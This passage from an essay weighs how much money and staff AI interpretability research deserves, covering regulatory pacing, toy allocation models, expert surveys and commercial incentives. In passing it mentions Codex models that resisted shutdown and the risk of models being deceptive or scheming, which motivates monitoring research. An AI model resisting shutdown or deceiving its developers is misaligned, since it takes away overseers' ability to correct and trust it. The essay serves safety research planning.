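The other way to improve the odds is to reduce n. In 2025 Amodei hoped that export controls would give democratic countries a lead they could use to work on interpretability. In 2026 he called for a slowdown more directly, though he still opposes a general pause. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

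A single 90-day wait would do little for basic science. If understanding doubles twice a year, it gains half a doubling in that time, out of the ten in the example above. But 90 days is long enough to build and test monitors for the new model, since the main stage of training an NLA can take less than two days.

Repeated waits could matter more. Suppose capability doubles with each generation of models and a generation takes six months. If understanding also doubles twice a year, the gap never closes. Adding 60 to 90 days to every generation would make each one last eight or nine months, and understanding would then close a thousandfold gap in 15 to 20 years. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. The rule might also slow interpretability research, unless it let researchers use the new model for safety work.

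Even if AI agents turn out to be excellent interpretability researchers, reaching a given level of capability more slowly gives people more time for their own research. Suppose again that people's research doubles understanding every two years. Capability would take five years to double ten times at two doublings a year, or ten years at one. If the agents' contribution depends only on how capable they are, it is the same on both paths. But people would contribute two and a half more doublings of understanding on the slower path, so the gap between capability and understanding would be nearly six times smaller.

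Companies have little reason to slow down alone, and Anthropic no longer promises to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which the advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also listed deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied that the company needed the policy change for flexibility, and that the deals were ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. He pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying Mythos, and argued that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier.

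That position is coherent, but most of the extra time would depend on laws that don't yet exist and on countries those laws wouldn't cover.

How much a delay helps also depends on how quickly interpretability research is moving. A year with no gain in capability would remove two of the ten doublings if understanding doubled twice a year, but only half of one if it doubled every two years. Slowing development is therefore worth more when interpretability is well staffed and has promising ideas to pursue.

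## What another researcher or dollar would buy

A field can do a lot of good overall and still be a poor place to add another researcher. The first researchers to look inside a model can choose the most promising problems, while later ones take the remaining problems or duplicate each other's work. By the argument from stakes, a billion dollars spent on interpretability could be worth far more than it costs, but a funder still needs to know what the same money would do elsewhere.

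### Dividing 400 people

Suppose 400 people work on AI safety, x of them on interpretability and y on everything else, such as outside testing and governance. Suppose too that the value of all their work is

ln(x) + 3 ln(y)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises ever more slowly, so each new person adds less than the one before. The 3 means that a 1 per cent increase in staff does three times as much good in other safety work as in interpretability.

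With x people in interpretability and y in other work, one more person adds about 1/x in interpretability or 3/y elsewhere. The best split of 400 people makes these equal, with 100 in interpretability and 300 in other work. At 200 each, one more person adds 0.005 in interpretability or 0.015 elsewhere, so moving someone out of interpretability gains about three times what it loses. Moving 100 people would do as much good as hiring 56 more and keeping the even split. If the funder could hire people but not move them, the next 400 hires should all go to other work.

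That advice depends on the 3, which is an invented number, and people disagree about the real one. If the real number were one-third, the best split would be 300 people in interpretability and 100 elsewhere. Starting from 200 in each, moving one person into interpretability would then gain three times as much as it lost.

Even a funder who was sure the weight was 3 might not know whether to expand or shrink the field, because the headcounts are so rough. The 2025 estimates put 130 to 260 people in interpretability, out of about 600 in technical safety. With a weight of 3, the best number out of 600 is 150, so the field should grow if it has 130 people and shrink if it has 260.

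The two kinds of work may also help each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) recommends using interpretability to find where alignment training has failed and to direct testers towards particular circuits. That is a good reason to do both, but not by itself a reason to favour interpretability. The split of 100 to 300 also maximises x × y³, a formula in which each kind of work is useless without the other.

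### Lower returns now, or none until later

Returns might not diminish as smoothly as they do in this example. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) records a discussion of how complete an explanation has to be. The sceptics estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance, measured against a very crude baseline, would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might therefore miss everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessor. They thought a complete account of a large model would need to capture about 99 per cent.

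Nanda's side's best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. Researchers could explain 77 per cent of its effect, or 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific explanation. Nanda's side also doubted that anyone needed to explain 99 per cent, since GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, which researchers could try to explain.

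If the sceptics are right about the threshold, one extra researcher barely improves the chance of fully understanding a model, although a thousand might improve it a lot. A funder who agrees with them should pay for a very large effort or for something else. The threshold matters much less for partial methods, which can be useful long before anyone explains 99 per cent of a model.

The sceptics still called mechanistic interpretability "a reasonable bet to put some resources in". They were willing to support it for a while even if it achieved less per hour than other research, much as governments subsidise young industries. In return, they wanted researchers to try other methods on the same problems and compare the results. Some of those comparisons now exist. Anthropic, for example, tested an AI auditor with and without a natural language autoencoder.

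They also doubted that even very good interpretability would cut the odds of a model being deceptive by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold cut in the odds would still be valuable, since it would lower a developer's estimated probability of deception from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

### How specialists rank the work

The most relevant survey is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability between December 2024 and March 2025. "Importance" meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. "Tractability" meant that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying their two average ratings.

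| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of new capabilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related traits | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of model reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
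| Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

These specialists were much keener on testing and using interpretability methods than on looking for more features and circuits. Testing and using methods was also among the five areas where their scores varied least, while feature and circuit analysis had the second most variation. These results fit the case for pragmatic interpretability and suggest that whether "interpretability" deserves more money is too broad a question.

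The exact ranks deserve little weight. The seven raters disagreed so much about the importance of feature and circuit analysis that a conventional margin of error runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and they chose areas they knew, so some probably rated their own work. The two-year horizon also disadvantages basic science. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggest that understanding how models reason may need a larger and longer programme.

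In February 2026, a different group, 59 people about to attend a meeting on existential risk, each chose up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

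The organisers didn't list interpretability separately, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. A low rank may also mean that respondents thought technical research already had enough money, not that it was unimportant. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, and guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted part of this criticism but thought the results roughly reflected the attendees' views.

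Two years earlier, the specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance. The later survey does not show that interpretability has since lost favour. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* describes the 17 earlier interviews as loosely structured and unrepresentative. The questions also differed, since someone can be excited about a field and still think the next dollar should go elsewhere.

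### Scarce funds and different people

In the discussion under Segerie's 2023 critique, one participant defended doing some interpretability because it would help people think more clearly about deception. Segerie agreed that earlier research had helped him understand deep learning. But he answered that safety work was short of funds, so an hour of interpretability research should be judged by how much it would achieve compared with an hour of something else.

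The defender replied that researchers aren't interchangeable. Conceptual work, such as reasoning about how an AI might come to deceive its makers, offers few quick ways to test ideas and is hard to enter. Interpretability gives faster feedback, has more settled methods and suits people already trained in machine learning. Researchers who never feel they are making progress also tend to do poor work. The defender still thought anyone able to do either well should choose conceptual work. A third participant thought this was mostly a false choice, because the best conceptual work would grow out of experiments.

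In the example with 200 people in each kind of work, a place outside interpretability is worth three times as much as one inside it, so moving someone helps only if they would be more than a third as productive in the new job. A specialist who would be a quarter as productive should stay in interpretability, while a newcomer who would be equally good at both should join the other work. The disagreement therefore matters most for students and people changing careers, who haven't yet built skills they would lose by moving.

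The fact that interpretability is easy to enter is a weaker argument for giving it more money. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reports that one organiser's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Interpretability places at MATS, a mentoring programme, were among the hardest to get, and some rejected applicants lost motivation. If plenty of good people are already applying, a grant to attract more of them would achieve little.

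However, Segerie may have overstated how many newcomers meant to stay in the field. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, someone who had run the training course where 14 of 16 projects were on interpretability explained that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students often chose the subject because they had spent time around people who worked on it. Another critic thought interpretability was crowded mainly because people saw no equally promising alternative, and that the best remedy would be to make a detailed case for other work.

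Segerie later became more hopeful about interpretability because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, but stood by the post's view of priorities. These positions are consistent because better results make the whole field more valuable without showing that it has too few people.

### Obstacles that money removes slowly

Attendees of the 2026 meeting broadly agreed that AI safety lacked talent more than funding. One respondent wanted to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and complained that most fellowships work as internship programmes for the AI companies. If that is right, funding more beginners may mainly help those companies hire.

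Suppose 20 supervisors can each guide five beginners. Paying for 200 beginners instead of 100 would halve the attention each one gets. If a beginner needs four years to become a good supervisor, money spent today won't ease the shortage of supervisors until the end of 2030, which may be too late if very capable AI arrives before then.

But a laboratory may be short of talent because it can't match company salaries. Of the 31 people in O'Brien and colleagues' survey who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Higher pay could bring experienced people into interpretability quickly, although some would come from other safety work.

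Access to frontier models is also hard to buy. Google DeepMind's team, for example, couldn't examine the Codex models that resisted shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access, for example through public computing programmes or arrangements supervised by regulators. Subsidised access would help most with audits and incident investigations. Basic research depends on it less, since researchers still have much to learn from open models like Llama and tiny ones like those in AlgZoo.

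Computing power is easier to buy, and many experiments need little of it. Extra money for computing is most useful to academic groups that have a good experiment but can't afford to run it, such as an experiment that stores activations on the scale of Gemma Scope 2.

The shortage of good measures may be the most serious obstacle, because it affects how well every other researcher's time is spent. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field mainly lacks ways to judge its results, rather than new methods. They would judge work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a common five-dimension framework for evaluating claims in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In their survey of the field, they also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit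 the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

Suppose that 50 of 200 researchers are working on methods that don't help, and that a team of ten could build a test that shows this. The team would free five people for other work for every one it used. Few other projects could offer such a return, but that return depends on researchers believing the test and changing what they do. The Google DeepMind team did change course after sparse autoencoders did badly in practical tests. Still, a test that measures only immediate usefulness could also lead researchers to abandon work that needed more time.

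### Whether companies would pay anyway

A grant for a project that a company would have funded anyway mostly saves the company money. For example, if a foundation gives $10 million for tools to monitor commercial models, and companies respond by cutting $8 million from their planned spending, the grant pays for only $2 million of extra research.

There is good evidence that companies will pay for some interpretability. For example, Goodfire has attracted investment, OpenAI has an arrangement with Goodfire, and Google and Anthropic run probes on live traffic. Interpretability tools help companies debug models, prevent misuse and reassure customers. Better understanding can also improve the product.

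The commercial case is less certain than the investment suggests. Developing a reliable method and running it on a large model can be expensive, and engineers may find the same improvement by experiment. For example, they often have a fair idea of which training data will help on a particular benchmark. Investors are also betting on future sales, so their investment isn't evidence that the tools already earn back what they cost.

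Companies have weaker reasons to fund research that might delay a release. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can benefit from understating a model's capabilities if regulation depends on them, and so may not invest enough in finding hidden ones. The same incentive could lead developers to underinvest in searching for deception. Public and charitable money will therefore probably add most in work whose results a company can't sell or might not welcome, such as independent audits, open tools and basic research on small models.

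Potts suggests that the field "diversify away from AI safety" as another way to bring in money and people. He also recommends deeper theory and more practical improvements to models. Diversifying could persuade more of his colleagues to join and give companies more reason to pay. A funder who cares only about safety would get less safety work per new researcher, and might worry about how the others were improving models.

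### Effects on AI capability

Potts counts better models among interpretability's successes. Segerie considers some of the same results harmful, including the designs that came from studying induction heads. Segerie's other example involves the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output. If the right word is visible halfway through, the model can skip the remaining layers and answer faster. Engineers have sped up models this way using a very similar method, although they didn't cite the logit lens.

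Segerie expects interpretability to help capability research more easily than safety, because developers can measure speed and accuracy but have no clear measure of safety. He also quotes a researcher who once doubted the danger, having seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory. The researcher began to worry because testing new designs by trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers might turn to interpretability for ideas.

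So far, though, most improvements seem to have come from larger models and from trial and error. Potts himself grants that interpretability doesn't look prominent among AI's main advances, but he thinks this impression is unfair. Capability research also has far more people and money, so developers might soon have made many of the same improvements without interpretability research. Knowing what a model can do has safety benefits too. One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* thought much of interpretability's value lay in evaluating capabilities, and gave the example of a network trained only to predict Othello moves, which turned out to represent the state of the board.

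Other safety research can also speed up AI. The specialists ranked predicting which capabilities will emerge as models grow first, but one of them worried that advances in capability could cancel out the benefits of this work.

If each unit of safety value from interpretability also brought half a unit of harm through faster AI development, its weight would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the best number of interpretability researchers, out of 400 people, would fall from 100 to 57. But if other safety work did harm in the same proportion, the best number would still be 100. To justify moving people out of interpretability on these grounds, a critic has to show that it speeds up AI more, per unit of safety value, than the work they would do instead.
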